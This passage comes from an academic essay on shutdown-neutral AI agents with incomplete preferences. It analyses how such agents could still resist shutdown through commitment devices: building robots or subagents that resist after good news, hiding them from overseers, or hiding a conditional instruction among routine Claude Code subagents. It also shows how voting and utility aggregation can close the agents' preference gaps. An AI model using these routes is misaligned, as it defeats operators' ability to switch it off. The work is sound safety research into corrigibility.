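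The agent still has its preference gap, and it gives no weight to the robot making a long life more likely. It favors the robot because the robot changes the mix of long lives. Some profitable cases move into the long-life group and raise its average, just as a team's average height rises, without anyone growing, when a tall player joins.

Let h be the probability of late shutdown without the extra money, t the probability of late shutdown with it, and b the extra money. Given late shutdown, the agent expects to earn the basic $2 plus

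b × t/(h + t).

The robot raises t from 0.1 to 0.4, which increases the second term from $0.50 to about $1.33. If h were zero, this term would equal b for any t, and the robot would add nothing.

That is the agent's situation once it has seen the coin land tails. In Thornley's example of this later choice, resisting shutdown costs $1. If the agent allows shutdown, it earns a further $1 if shutdown is early and $4 if it is late. If it resists, it earns nothing if shutdown is early and $3 if it is late. Resisting raises the chance of late shutdown from 20 to 80 per cent, but a neutral agent ignores that and allows shutdown. If the coin landed heads, the agent can't earn more by running longer.

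So the agent would not resist after either result, but before the toss it wants something else to resist for it. This is the same conflict with the Independence axiom that neutral agents showed earlier. It leads to resistance only if the agent can commit itself by building something that will act later, whether or not the agent then wants it to. An exact copy might work, since a neutral agent may still try to keep another agent running. The agent could also change its own preferences. Thornley acknowledges this possibility, and *Why Not Subagents?* predicts it for agents with incomplete preferences in general.

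### The break-even price

Thornley's main reply is that commitments use up resources. In his more realistic version of the example, the robot costs $1 at the first step, and the agent does not build it. The table shows the agent's expected earnings at various robot prices, counting a dollar equally at both lengths.

| | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
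| Free robot | $2.00 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Robot for $0.30 | $1.70 | $3.03 | $4.73 |
| Robot for $1 | $1.00 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

The agent pays for the robot whether shutdown is early or late, so a price of c lowers the total by 2c. The break-even price is half the robot's gain of about $0.83, or roughly $0.42. Under Neutrality+, the agent prefers to build the robot at any price below that. Above $0.83, the robot leaves the agent worse off at both lengths, so Neutrality alone rules it out. An ordinary maximiser would pay up to $0.90, about twice as much as the agent, because it also values the greater chance of a long life.

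The threshold depends on details that designers may not control. It grows in proportion to the prize, so if tails were worth $3,000 instead of $3, the agent would pay up to about $417. It also depends on how reliably people can stop the agent after good news, with and without the robot. The robot is most valuable to the agent when people would almost always succeed without it and almost never with it, which would raise the break-even price in the original example to about $0.75.

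Designers control how much each length counts, but here safety conflicts with usefulness. To make an agent invest for the future, they might have it act as if early shutdown were unlikely. If they give late shutdown nine times the weight of early shutdown, the threshold is again $0.75. Adding more possible lengths can lower the threshold, because the agent counts the price once for each length. With ten equally weighted lengths and a robot that helps at only one of them, the threshold would be about $0.08. But a robot that keeps the agent running may well help at several of the longer lengths.

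### Visible and hidden robots

Thornley next replies that a neutral agent will commit itself in the cheapest way available, which will probably be easy to notice. He compares a hidden robot that costs $1 with a visible one that costs $0.50 but makes immediate shutdown 99 per cent likely. The neutral agent prefers the visible robot because it costs less and the agent doesn't care about the greater chance of immediate shutdown. With equal weights, both robots are too expensive to build, but the argument also works for cheaper ones. If a hidden robot costs $0.30 and a visible one $0.20, their totals are $4.73 and $4.93, so the agent builds the visible robot and people almost certainly switch the agent off at once.

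This result depends on people responding by shutting down the agent. If the agent expected them only to remove the robot, a visible robot would bring it no benefit, and the agent's total would be $4.10, compared with $4.73 with a hidden robot. The agent would then hide the robot, for the same reason the paperclip maker hid its resisting subagent.

Hiding the robot must also take extra resources. If both robots take the same resources and people would respond to the visible one only by shutting the agent down, the agent has no reason to choose the visible one.

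### Switching off after bad news

Agents can also manage the news in the other direction. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Before the toss, the agent can build a small arm that will press its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The agent chooses as if it were certain that the button will not be pressed. Without the arm, that assumption reveals nothing about the coin, so the expected utility is 5. With the arm, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads, so the expected utility is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds.

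Thornley expects neutral agents to prefer this kind of commitment, and he considers it fairly harmless. The agents would arrange to shut down immediately after any news except the very best, so they would gain little by also resisting shutdown after the best news.

In the robot example, suppose the agent builds a device that shuts it down early after heads and works 99 per cent of the time. Nearly all late shutdowns then follow tails, and the average given late shutdown rises from $2.50 to about $4.86. Adding the robot that resists after tails would raise it only to about $4.96, so the most the agent would pay for the robot falls from $0.42 to about $0.05.

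That is a strong reply when the agent can easily press its own shutdown button. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't might commit itself to doing damage after disappointing news, so that people shut it down. Operators could weaken that motive by making it easy for an agent to have itself switched off, since a neutral agent would then have no reason to choose a harder method.

Even the harmless version makes an agent less useful. Suppose the agent could still earn $1 at the third step after heads. It would gain by switching itself off after heads, and a perfectly reliable device would cost its user $0.50 on average. Thorstad calls such performance losses a safety tax, and the tax would be high for an agent that stopped working after most ordinary results.

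Thornley adds that any remaining resistance would be only as likely as the best possible news. But the best news for an agent with bad goals may be that it has gained control of something important, which is when people would most want to stop it. Soares and colleagues point out that, under their own design, the agent has an incentive to change people if they tend to shut it down after what it regards as very good news.

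### The cost of starting another agent

Thornley's example involves building a robot, but software agents can now start other agents with very little effort. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes subagents that Claude starts on its own when a task suits them. They run in the background by default. Up to 20 can run at once, up to three layers below the main conversation, and there is no limit on the total number in a session. For tasks that need the same context, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation costs less than a fresh one because it can reuse text the model has already processed.

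Starting a new subagent isn't expensive either. According to a post by recca0120, one user measured about 4,700 wasted tokens (the word fragments that models process) each time a built-in subagent started, roughly the length of a long article. Delegation can even save money. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* notes that long sessions drive up token costs and recommends subagents for side tasks. If an agent already has a good reason to start a subagent, also asking it to watch for a piece of news may add very little to the cost.

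Agents cost more the longer they run, because each member of a team uses tokens until it exits. Anthropic estimates that teams use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the members plan before acting. But an agent need not keep a subagent running to wait for news. Claude Code supports scheduled tasks and hooks, scripts that run automatically when a certain event occurs. Claude Code costs businesses an average of about $13 per developer per active day. At that rate, the $417 that an agent would pay for a robot in the $3,000 version of the example would cover 32 days of ordinary use.

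These tools are widely used. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Such wide use suggests that the price of starting a subagent is a weak deterrent when the stakes are high, though the figures cover ordinary work and are not evidence that any agent manages the news.

Giving the subagent the power to resist would probably be the harder part. A subagent in Claude Code works under permission rules, and when it needs approval for an action, the request appears in the user's main session with the subagent's name. If the user stops a subagent, a message from Claude does not restart it. Such controls support Thornley's point that people can make it hard for agents to commit themselves, provided that the agent cannot easily bypass the controls.

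Claude Code's records also offer some support for his claim that commitments will be visible. Users can see running subagents in a list, with nested ones arranged as a tree, and can open transcripts of their work. But in an interactive terminal session, users get back only the top subagent's summary, and a conditional instruction might be one line in a long transcript. Where subagents are routine, an agent may not need extra resources to keep such a line from attracting attention.

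### Holding the news fixed

Another remedy is to change how the agent compares its options. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem in their design. In the robot example, the agent would ask what it would earn if shutdown were late, while keeping the odds of the coin at fifty-fifty. It would earn $2 after heads and $5 after tails, an average of $3.50 with or without the robot. If shutdown were early, it would earn $2 either way. The robot would add nothing to these earnings, so any price would count against buying it. The device that switches the agent off after heads would lose its appeal for the same reason.

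Under Neutrality, the agent instead compares lotteries conditional on each length, and learning that shutdown was late changes the odds that the coin landed heads. Thornley notes that the problem can arise even for an agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges actions by their effects, because the agent need only condition on the length of its life, not on its own choice. Designers would therefore have to train agents to make the counterfactual comparison. In Cullen and colleagues' mayoral speech test, both ways of reasoning favour leaving the shutdown time alone, so the result does not show which one the models had learned.

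## Voting and ranking rules with incomplete preferences

Agents can also decide together, by voting or by merging their rankings into one. Suppose ten POST agents share a server, so one switch shuts them all down, and they need a joint plan. Plan S ends in early shutdown. Plans L and L+ both end in late shutdown, but L+ makes one more paperclip. Every agent prefers L+ to L and has a preference gap between S and each of the other two plans. Whether the group also has these gaps depends on the rule for combining the rankings.

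### Complete group rankings

Under the strict Pareto rule, a group prefers one option to another if every member does. If the group's ranking must follow this rule and be complete and transitive, the group prefers L+ to L.

If the group had no preference between S and L and none between S and L+, completeness would make it indifferent in both cases. Transitivity would then make it indifferent between L and L+, which contradicts its preference for L+. So the group must have a preference between S and at least one of the long plans.

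The argument has the same form as Thornley's theorem about single agents, but here no member has the preference that the group ends up with. Suppose the rule also satisfies pairwise independence, which means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. (Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from the Independence axiom for lotteries.) The group must then rank S and L the same way whenever every member has a preference gap between S and L. Whoever wrote the rule has therefore determined that ranking in advance, regardless of the members' other preferences.

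The rule also can't rank S between the two long plans or level with either of them. Suppose the members all preferred L to L+ instead, perhaps because they wanted fewer paperclips, but kept their preference gaps between S and each long plan. By pairwise independence, S would have to keep the same relation to each long plan as before. Those relations would determine how the long plans compare, so the ranking would be the same in both cases and would contradict the members' unanimous preference in at least one. The rule therefore has to rank S above both long plans or below both.

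If there are at least two plans of each length, the same reasoning applies to every plan, so the group must prefer every early shutdown to every late one, or the reverse. Ten agents with no preference about when they shut down would then form a group that would give up any number of paperclips to get the shutdown time it prefers.

Even this kind of rule fails if members can have gaps between any two options, not only between plans of different lengths. Suppose no member ranks any two of A, B and C against each other, and the group finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C. If every member then comes to prefer C to A but keeps the other two gaps, pairwise independence keeps the group's rankings of A against B and B against C unchanged, so the group must still find A at least as good as C. But the strict Pareto rule requires it to prefer C to A.

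Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, prove several results of this kind for rules that turn incomplete rankings into complete ones without ties. They show that even a dictatorship can violate pairwise independence, because the dictator may leave some pairs unranked and the rule must then rank them without creating a cycle.

Giving up pairwise independence would let the members' other preferences influence where the group ranks S. But the first proof did not use that condition, so the group would still have a preference between S and at least one long plan.

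### The unanimity rule

The gaps can survive if the voting rule allows the group's ranking to be incomplete. Under the unanimity rule, the group finds one option at least as good as another exactly when every member does. The group therefore has a gap between S and L if even one member does. If nine of ten agents preferred L to S and the tenth had a gap, the group would still have a gap, because the tenth agent does not find L at least as good as S.

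The resulting ranking is always transitive. If every member finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then every member finds A at least as good as C, and so does the group.

The drawback is that the group also has a gap wherever its members disagree. If ten members with complete rankings each ordered a pair of options by tossing a coin, they would all agree only once in 512 tries on average. Agents that serve the same user would agree more often, but agents with different goals may disagree about many plans of the same length, and a POST agent is useful because of its preferences between such plans.

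Unlike the gap that the ten POST agents share, gaps caused by disagreement can close when an option improves enough for everyone to prefer it.

### Abstentions and majorities

Many groups require only a majority. One such rule counts only the preferences that members express, so a member with a gap between two options abstains. If nine agents have a gap between S and L and the tenth prefers L, the vote is 1 to 0 and the group prefers L. The nine abstain on every choice between an early and a late plan, so the group adopts the tenth agent's ranking on those choices. The nine still outvote the tenth agent on choices between plans of the same length.

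*Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) describes a different majority rule. The group prefers A to B only if the members who prefer A outnumber those who prefer B and those with a gap combined, so a gap counts as a vote against A. The table shows what a group of ten would prefer under each rule.

| Members who prefer L to S | Members with a gap | Unanimity rule | Majority of expressed preferences | Majority with gaps counted against |
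|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | No preference | L | No preference |
| 5 | 5 | No preference | L | No preference |
| 6 | 4 | No preference | L | L |
| 10 | 0 | L | L | L |

POST agents can therefore keep the gap open under the second majority rule as long as they make up at least half the group.

Treating gaps as abstentions can also produce cycles. Suppose the tenth agent dislikes paperclips and prefers L to S and S to L+. The group then prefers L to S by 1 to 0, S to L+ by 1 to 0, and L+ to L by 9 to 1, so whichever plan it picks, it prefers another.

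Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, gives an example with three people who might become scholars, artisans or artists. Each of them prefers a higher rank within a career but has a gap between any two careers, whatever the ranks. There are six possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
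|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scholar, A | Artisan, A+ | Artist, A− |
| 2 | Scholar, A− | Artisan, A | Scholar, A+ |
| 3 | Artist, A+ | Artisan, A− | Scholar, A |
| 4 | Artist, A | Artist, A+ | Scholar, A− |
| 5 | Artist, A− | Artist, A | Artist, A+ |
| 6 | Scholar, A+ | Artist, A− | Artist, A |

Two people prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2, and the third has a gap because her career changes. The same pattern holds between each outcome and the next one down the table, and between outcome 6 and outcome 1, with outcome 6 preferred. If gaps count as abstentions, each of these votes is 2 to 0 and the majority preferences form a cycle.

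Sakamoto proves that such cycles can arise in a group of any size, even if the group ranks one option above another only when all members but one prefer it and the remaining member does not prefer the other. The group can rule out these cycles only if a single member's gap can sometimes block what everyone else prefers. Sakamoto sees this as a serious problem for welfare economics because it would leave many comparisons unsettled. The same veto preserves the gap for the ten agents on the server.

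### Arrow's theorem and oligarchies

Majority voting can also produce cycles in groups whose members have no preference gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the classic example, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. One voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

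The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns a finite group choosing among at least three options, where every member has a complete and transitive ranking. A group has to adopt its rule before it knows what its members will prefer, so Arrow wanted a rule that works for every combination of such rankings. The rule must always produce a complete and transitive group ranking, which rules out cycles, and must satisfy the strict Pareto rule and pairwise independence. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all these conditions, meaning a rule with a single member whose every preference the group shares, whatever the others prefer.

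Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, keeps Arrow's other conditions but lets the group's ranking be incomplete. The dictator is then replaced by an oligarchy, a set of members who decide the group's preference when they all agree and who each have a veto. If one oligarch prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the group has a preference gap between A and B.

An oligarchy can have any number of members. With one member it is a dictatorship. If the rule has to treat everyone in the group alike and satisfy a slightly stronger Pareto condition, everyone belongs to the oligarchy and the group follows the unanimity rule. Weymark describes a trade-off in which a larger oligarchy shares power among more people but leaves more pairs of options unranked.

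Weymark's theorem assumes that every member has complete preferences. In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) prove a version in which members, as well as the group, can have gaps. In their version, the group finds one option at least as good as another exactly when every oligarch does. Their proof uses a further condition, groundedness: the group never finds one option at least as good as another unless at least one member does. Groundedness by itself keeps open any gap that all the members share, so the theorem assumes rather than proves that shared gaps survive.

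The theorem also covers preference gaps that only some members have. Suppose three of the ten agents on the server are oligarchs. If even one of the three is a POST agent, the group has no preference between early and late shutdown. But if all three prefer L to S, so does the group, even if the other seven are POST agents.

The proof also shows why completeness matters so much. A set of members is "winning" if the group finds one option at least as good as another when exactly those members do. Given the other conditions, transitivity ensures that a set that wins on one pair of options wins on every pair.

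Suppose that in a group of five, members 1, 2 and 3 form a winning set, and so do members 3, 4 and 5. Suppose also that everyone in the first set finds A at least as good as B, and everyone in the second finds B at least as good as C. Only member 3 belongs to both sets, so member 3 might be the only one who finds A at least as good as C. The group accepts the first two comparisons, so by transitivity it must also find A at least as good as C. Member 3 is therefore a winning set alone.

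In general, the overlap of any two winning sets is also a winning set. The oligarchy is the smallest winning set, found by taking overlaps until they can shrink no further. If the group's ranking must also be complete, then for any set of members, either that set or everyone outside it has to be winning. One can then keep splitting the oligarchy until a single member is left.

A group can also avoid a dictator by keeping completeness but requiring only strict preference to be transitive, as in a 1969 theorem by Allan Gibbard that Weymark proves again. The group is then indifferent when oligarchs disagree. It could be indifferent between S and L, and between S and L+, while preferring L+ to L. The proof at the start of the section doesn't rule this out, because it relied on indifference being transitive. But the group's lack of preference between S and L survives an improvement to L, so by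 the small-improvement test it is a preference gap, even though it is called indifference.

### Requiring a top or a bottom

Completeness is a strong requirement, and Pini and colleagues study a weaker one. They allow gaps in both the members' rankings and the group's, but the group must rank either all its top options (those with nothing above them) as equally good or all its bottom options (those with nothing below them) as equally good. With finitely many options, this means that some option is at least as good as all the others or at least as bad as all the others.

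They prove that a group with at least two members and at least three options must have a "weak dictator" if its rule satisfies strict Pareto and pairwise independence. The group never reverses this member's preferences. If the weak dictator prefers A to B, the group either agrees or has a gap between the two.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because under the unanimity rule every member is a weak dictator. Endriss and Grandi reach a stronger conclusion, that the group's ranking must always match that of a single member. Their assumptions are also stronger, since they require groundedness and apply the Pareto rule to "at least as good as" as well as to strict preference. If there were two oligarchs, one might rank all the options in the opposite order to the other. The group would then have a gap between every two options, and its ranking would have neither a top nor a bottom.

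A group made up only of POST agents cannot meet the requirement if its rule is grounded. No member finds any early plan at least as good as any late one, or the reverse, so no plan can be the group's overall best or worst. Making one of the agents a dictator wouldn't help, since its own ranking has no top or bottom either. The group could have a single best plan only if it ranked early plans against late ones, which would close its preference gap.

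### Acting without a preference

A group can choose between two plans without preferring either, so its preference gap can remain even when it has to act. Puppe and Tasnádi instead require complete rankings, reasoning that a choice has to be made in the end, so something must resolve the incompleteness.

A group can begin by ruling out any plan that it ranks below another available plan. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2023) treats choice from an incomplete ranking this way. With S, L and L+ available, the ten agents would rule out L and then need a default rule for choosing between S and L+.

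Thornley defines a preference as a reliable choice. A default rule therefore gives the group a standing preference if the group reliably picks the same plan whatever its starting point. The table shows the results of this test for S and L.

| Default rule | Starting from S, with L on offer | Starting from L, with S on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | S | L |
| Draw a fair lot | S or L | S or L |
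| Let a chair who prefers L choose | L | L |
| Always treat late shutdown as the status quo | L | L |

Suppose the group keeps its current plan unless the members support a change. It then has no standing preference and refuses to swap in either direction, much like the agent with a veto on trades in *Why Not Subagents?*. But the outcome depends on what counts as the status quo. If it is what happens when the group does nothing, the group lets a shutdown go ahead once someone has pressed the button. If the status quo is that the server keeps running, every shutdown is a change that needs the members' support. POST agents never prefer an early plan to a late one, so the group would always choose to keep running, however good the early plan was, just as if it strongly preferred late shutdown.

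A fair lot doesn't create a standing preference either. The odds stay the same when L improves to L+, so the group's behaviour still passes the test for a gap. But the group should draw only once and stick to the result, since it could lose a paperclip through repeated draws, just as a single agent can lose its chocolate chips through random swaps. A lot that picks L 99 times out of 100 is close to a standing preference, and that preference comes from whoever set the odds.

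The group could also draw lots among its members and let the winner decide. If nine members choose at random between S and L and the tenth always picks L, the group picks L with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent. The tenth member has far less influence than under a majority of expressed preferences, where it alone decides the outcome.

A chair with a preference gives the group a standing preference. Suppose the group follows the unanimity rule and the chair, who is also a member, decides whenever there is a gap. If the chair prefers L to S, the group cannot unanimously prefer S, so either it already prefers L or the chair picks L. The same holds for any other pair, which makes the chair a dictator in Arrow's sense. If the chair is a POST agent that chooses at random between plans of different lengths, the effect is the same as drawing lots.

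The group might instead replace its ranking with the most similar complete one. Nishimura and Ok measure similarity by counting, across every possible menu, the options that one ranking would allow the group to choose and the other would not. For S, L and L+, the nearest complete ranking puts S and L+ level, with L below both. It differs from the original on only one menu, the choice between S and L, where the original allows either plan and the replacement allows only S. So even the nearest complete ranking makes the group prefer early shutdown (S) to L.

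Standing preferences matter because a group may give up paperclips to satisfy them. Suppose S is about to happen, and the group could switch to a late plan that makes one paperclip fewer than L. A chair that cares enough about running longer would make the switch. The nine POST agents would have no preference against it, since they also have a preference gap between S and this worse late plan.

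## Pareto aggregation when options are lotteries

The ten agents on the server have so far voted as if each plan's result were certain. Usually a plan only makes early shutdown more or less likely, so the group has to rank lotteries. An agent's choices between lotteries show how it ranks the outcomes and how much it cares about each. An agent that risks S to get L+ instead of L cares less about avoiding S than one that refuses the risk. With this information, a group can reach a complete ranking without a dictator, but it can also close a gap that all its members share.

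### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members all have complete preferences over lotteries. Each member has one utility function and prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, and the group does the same with a function of its own. The group obeys the Pareto rule exactly when its function is a weighted sum of the members' functions:

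u₀(x) = θ₁u₁(x) + … + θₙuₙ(x) + γ,

where none of the weights θ is negative and γ is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

Take two agents that both want paperclips but disagree about shutdown:

| | L | L+ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group with weights 3 and 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Group with equal weights | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The group ranks S last with weights of 3 and 1, but is indifferent between S and L with equal weights. Both rankings obey the Pareto rule, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

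Harsanyi's theorem avoids the dictators of Arrow's theorem because it takes the members' preferences as fixed. It has no condition like pairwise independence, which links the group's ranking in one case to its ranking in cases where the members have different preferences. It does assume that the members agree about probabilities. Danan and colleagues note that the result becomes an impossibility theorem when members with different beliefs rank options by their own probability estimates. Agents that disagree about how likely someone is to press the shutdown button would therefore need to agree on a forecast first.

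### The theorem for members with gaps

Danan and colleagues extend the theorem to members and groups with utility sets. They assume that each set contains every average of its functions, which makes no difference to the preferences it represents. Their main result is that, under the Pareto rule, one can write every function in the group's set as

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where u₁ comes from the first member's set, u₂ from the second member's set, and so on. Again, no weight is negative. Both the weights and the choice of functions can differ from one group function to the next. Conversely, any group whose functions all have this form obeys the Pareto rule.

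The proof starts from the change in probabilities when the group swaps one lottery for another. Under Independence, the preference between the two lotteries depends only on this change. A member accepts a change if it doesn't lower expected utility under any utility function in the member's set. The Pareto rule requires the group to accept every change that all the members accept. So if a change lowers expected utility under a function in the group's set, it must also lower it under at least one function in some member's set.

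The weights then come from a standard result about convex sets. If a linear function never falls when every function on a list holds steady or rises, it must be a sum of those functions with non-negative weights. Several functions on the list may come from the same member, but their weighted average is also in that member's set, so it can replace them.

With infinitely many functions, the last step requires the set of all weighted sums to be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any sequence of sums that converges. Danan and colleagues give an example with four outcomes where the set isn't closed. The group's function assigns the outcomes the values 1, −1, 1 and −1. Weights of 4 and 5 on suitable functions from the two members produce roughly 1, −0.90, 1 and −1.10, and weights of 49 and 50 produce roughly 1, −0.99, 1 and −1.01. Larger weights come closer, but no pair of weights gives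 the exact function, even though the group obeys the Pareto rule.

This problem can't arise if each member's set consists of finitely many functions and their averages, or if the members agree at least minimally. When their preferences are complete, minimal agreement means that they all rank some pair of lotteries the same way, with no ties.

A weaker rule, Pareto indifference, requires only that the group be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group may then draw two functions from each member's set and give one of them a negative weight. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, explain that the weight can be negative because the rule lets the group respond to its members' preferences in the opposite direction. The group could prefer L to L+ even when all its members prefer L+ to L.

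### Closing a gap that every member has

Now give each of the ten agents a whole range of utility functions, one for every number k from −2 to 2:

| | L | L+ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 1 | k |

Every function ranks L+ above L. Some rank S above both long plans and others rank it below both, so each agent has a preference gap between S and L and another between S and L+.

A planner, either a person or a program, has to choose utilities for the group. The planner picks the function with k = −1 from every agent's set and adds up the ten functions. Since all ten are the same, the group ranks lotteries by that function, with L+ at 1, L at 0 and S at −1. The group now has complete preferences and prefers both long plans to S.

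This choice satisfies the Pareto rule. If every agent finds one lottery at least as good as another, all their functions rank it at least as high, including the one the planner picked. The strict version of the rule also holds.

The group will also make sacrifices because of its new preference. It is indifferent between L for certain and a coin flip between L+ and S. If a paperclip always counts as one unit of utility, the group will sacrifice up to 0.8 paperclips to cut the chance of early shutdown from 90 to 10 per cent. None of the ten agents prefers to make that sacrifice.

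Other choices of k give other rankings:

| Planner's choice of k | Group's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| −1 | L+, L, S |
| 0 | L+, then L and S level |
| 0.5 | L+, S, L |
| 1 | L+ and S level, then L |
| 2 | S, L+, L |

No value of k preserves the gap. Even k = 0, which looks like a neutral compromise, makes the group prefer L+ to S. The planner can also pick different values of k for different agents, and the group's k is then their weighted average. Preserving the gap requires keeping more than one function.

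Under Harsanyi's theorem, if all members have the same complete preferences, a group that isn't indifferent to everything must have those preferences too. Kurata and Nakamura point out that this fails when members with incomplete preferences share a utility set, because the planner may keep as small a part of the set as it likes. They propose an axiom that forbids this.

Economists often have reasons to narrow a utility set. For example, Danan and colleagues mention that a person's preferences may be complete but only partly known to an observer. A planner who picks k = −1 might then be reasonably guessing the person's real view of S. But a POST agent has no hidden value of k to guess, so a planner who picks one adds a preference about shutdown that the agent's designers trained it not to have.

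Making the gap larger doesn't help. Each agent in the example accepts a change in probabilities only if the gain in the chance of L+ is at least twice the change in the chance of S. These accepted changes restrict the planner to a k from −2 to 2. With the unlimited gaps that Thornley wants, an agent accepts a change only if it leaves the chance of S unchanged, so k can be any number. The Pareto rule then doesn't limit how the group trades paperclips against the chance of early shutdown. The planner could pick k = −1,000 and have the group sacrifice up to 800 paperclips for the same reduction in risk.

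### An open problem about weights and functions

Danan and colleagues show that a planner can't always separate the choice of which of each member's functions to use from the choice of how much weight to give each member. In their example, one member has a single function and the other has two, along with the averages of those two. The group's set is built from two weighted sums. One gives the first member a weight of 3/4 and the second member 1/4, using the second member's first function. The other reverses the weights and uses the second member's second function. The group obeys the Pareto rule, but its weights depend on which of the second member's functions it uses.

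They showed in an earlier paper that a form of pairwise independence separates the two decisions. But the same condition makes the group use every function in every member's set. The ten agents would then keep their gap, because the planner could not select k = −1 alone.

Danan and colleagues leave open the problem of finding weaker conditions that keep the decisions separate and still let the group select among its members' functions. Such conditions would be useful in most of economics, since a group with fewer gaps can settle more questions, but they are a weakness for agents whose safety depends on a gap, because selection could close it.

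It would also be hard to tell afterwards what a planner had done. If a group of two such agents has k = −1, the planner may have used −1 for both, −2 for one and 0 for the other with equal weights, or −2 and 2 with weights of 3 and 1. All three produce the same choices, so an observer who sees the group resist shutdown can't tell whose functions are responsible.

### Gaps that no member has

The theorem also allows a group to have gaps when none of its members does. The two agents with complete preferences, one with S at −2 and the other with S at 2, form such a group if the group keeps the function for every possible pair of weights instead of settling on one pair. After rescaling, its utility set contains exactly the functions with k from −2 to 2. The group therefore has the same preferences as any one of the ten agents on the server, even though its two members have opposite preferences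 about shutdown.

Only the rankings match. Each of the two agents would still give up paperclips to get its way, so we can't infer from the group's gap what its members will do when they act alone.

Such a group may also prefer a lottery to an outcome without preferring any of the lottery's possible results to that outcome. In the earlier coin-flip example, one utility function gave outcomes A, B and C the values 4, 0 and 1, and the other gave them 0, 4 and 1. If two agents have one of these functions each, both prefer a fair coin flip between A and B to C, because the flip has an expected utility of 2 for each of them. Under the strict Pareto rule, the group must prefer the flip too. But if the group ranks outcomes only when its members agree, it prefers neither A nor B to C.

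The group therefore violates Negative Dominance, the axiom Lederman proposed to rule out such preferences, although both its members satisfy it. If A and B end in late shutdown and C ends in early shutdown, the group prefers guaranteed late shutdown to guaranteed early shutdown, even though it prefers neither A nor B to C. Thornley relies on Negative Dominance to show that a POST agent has no such preference.

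Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, use a similar conflict to argue that outcomes are not incomparable in value. They show that Negative Dominance and a Pareto-style principle they call Personal Good together rule out various kinds of incompleteness. They also concede that the two principles conflict even without incompleteness when lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes and populations can be arbitrarily large, so at least one of the principles must have exceptions. For a group of agents, Negative Dominance seems easier to give up, because a group that keeps it may have to reject a lottery that every member wants.

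### Dropping continuity

Danan and colleagues assume continuity, which rules out caring infinitely more about one thing than another. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop this assumption and allow infinitely many members. They keep only two of the standard axioms for choice between lotteries, Independence and the requirement that "at least as good as" is transitive.

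Under these Pareto conditions, the utility of a finite group is still the sum of its members' utilities, but each utility can be a table of numbers. One option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well in every row. Within a row, the first number decides the comparison and later numbers only break ties, so the order of the numbers expresses absolute priorities. Preference gaps arise when different rows rank two options in opposite ways. Harsanyi's theorem covers the case where the table has just one number.

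Without continuity, a planner has even more freedom. If the ten agents have unlimited gaps, the group could rank lotteries by the chance of late shutdown and use paperclips only to break ties. It would then give up any number of paperclips for the smallest increase in that chance. The group would still obey the strict Pareto rule, because its members have preferences only between lotteries with the same chance of S, and it ranks those by paperclips as they do.

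McCarthy and colleagues add a condition for members with gaps. If one member has a gap between two options and everyone else finds the first at least as good as the second, the group must not find the first at least as good as the second. So if nine agents preferred L to S and the tenth had a gap between them, the group could not prefer L to S.

Oddly, this condition preserves a gap that one member has but not a gap that all ten share. When all ten have a gap between L and S, nobody finds L at least as good as S, so the condition doesn't apply. The planner who picks k = −1 for ten identical agents satisfies it, along with all the other Pareto conditions in the paper. The condition would constrain the planner more if some choices created a gap for one agent and left the others indifferent, but a single switch shuts down all ten agents.

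### Why utility sets do not fit neutral agents

Both generalisations of Harsanyi's theorem assume Independence, which neutral agents violate. The agents with k from −2 to 2 have the preference gap that POST requires but violate Neutrality.

The conflict arises for any utility set that contains a gap between S and L. At least one function in the set must put L above S, by some amount D. Compare allowing shutdown with resisting it, where resistance makes early shutdown less likely by δ and has a small cost whether shutdown comes early or late. On that function, the expected utility of allowing shutdown minus that of resisting is

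c − δD,

where c is the expected loss from the cost of resisting.

A neutral agent must allow shutdown however small c is, even if resisting adds only a one-in-a-million chance of losing a paperclip, because allowing is better at both lengths. But once c falls below δD, the function gives resisting a higher value, so the agent no longer finds allowing shutdown at least as good as resisting. Therefore, no utility set can have a gap between lengths and also satisfy Neutrality.

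Replacing the gap with indifference wouldn't solve the problem. Every function would have to give S the same value as L and, by the same argument, the same value as L+. L and L+ would then have the same value, and the agent could not prefer the extra paperclip. So no utility set represents a neutral agent that has any preferences between lives of the same length.

The difference matters for safety. In this example, resistance lowers the chance of early shutdown from 90 to 10 per cent and loses the agent the same number of paperclips at both lengths, with each paperclip worth one unit of utility. The table shows how large that loss must be before each agent reliably allows shutdown.

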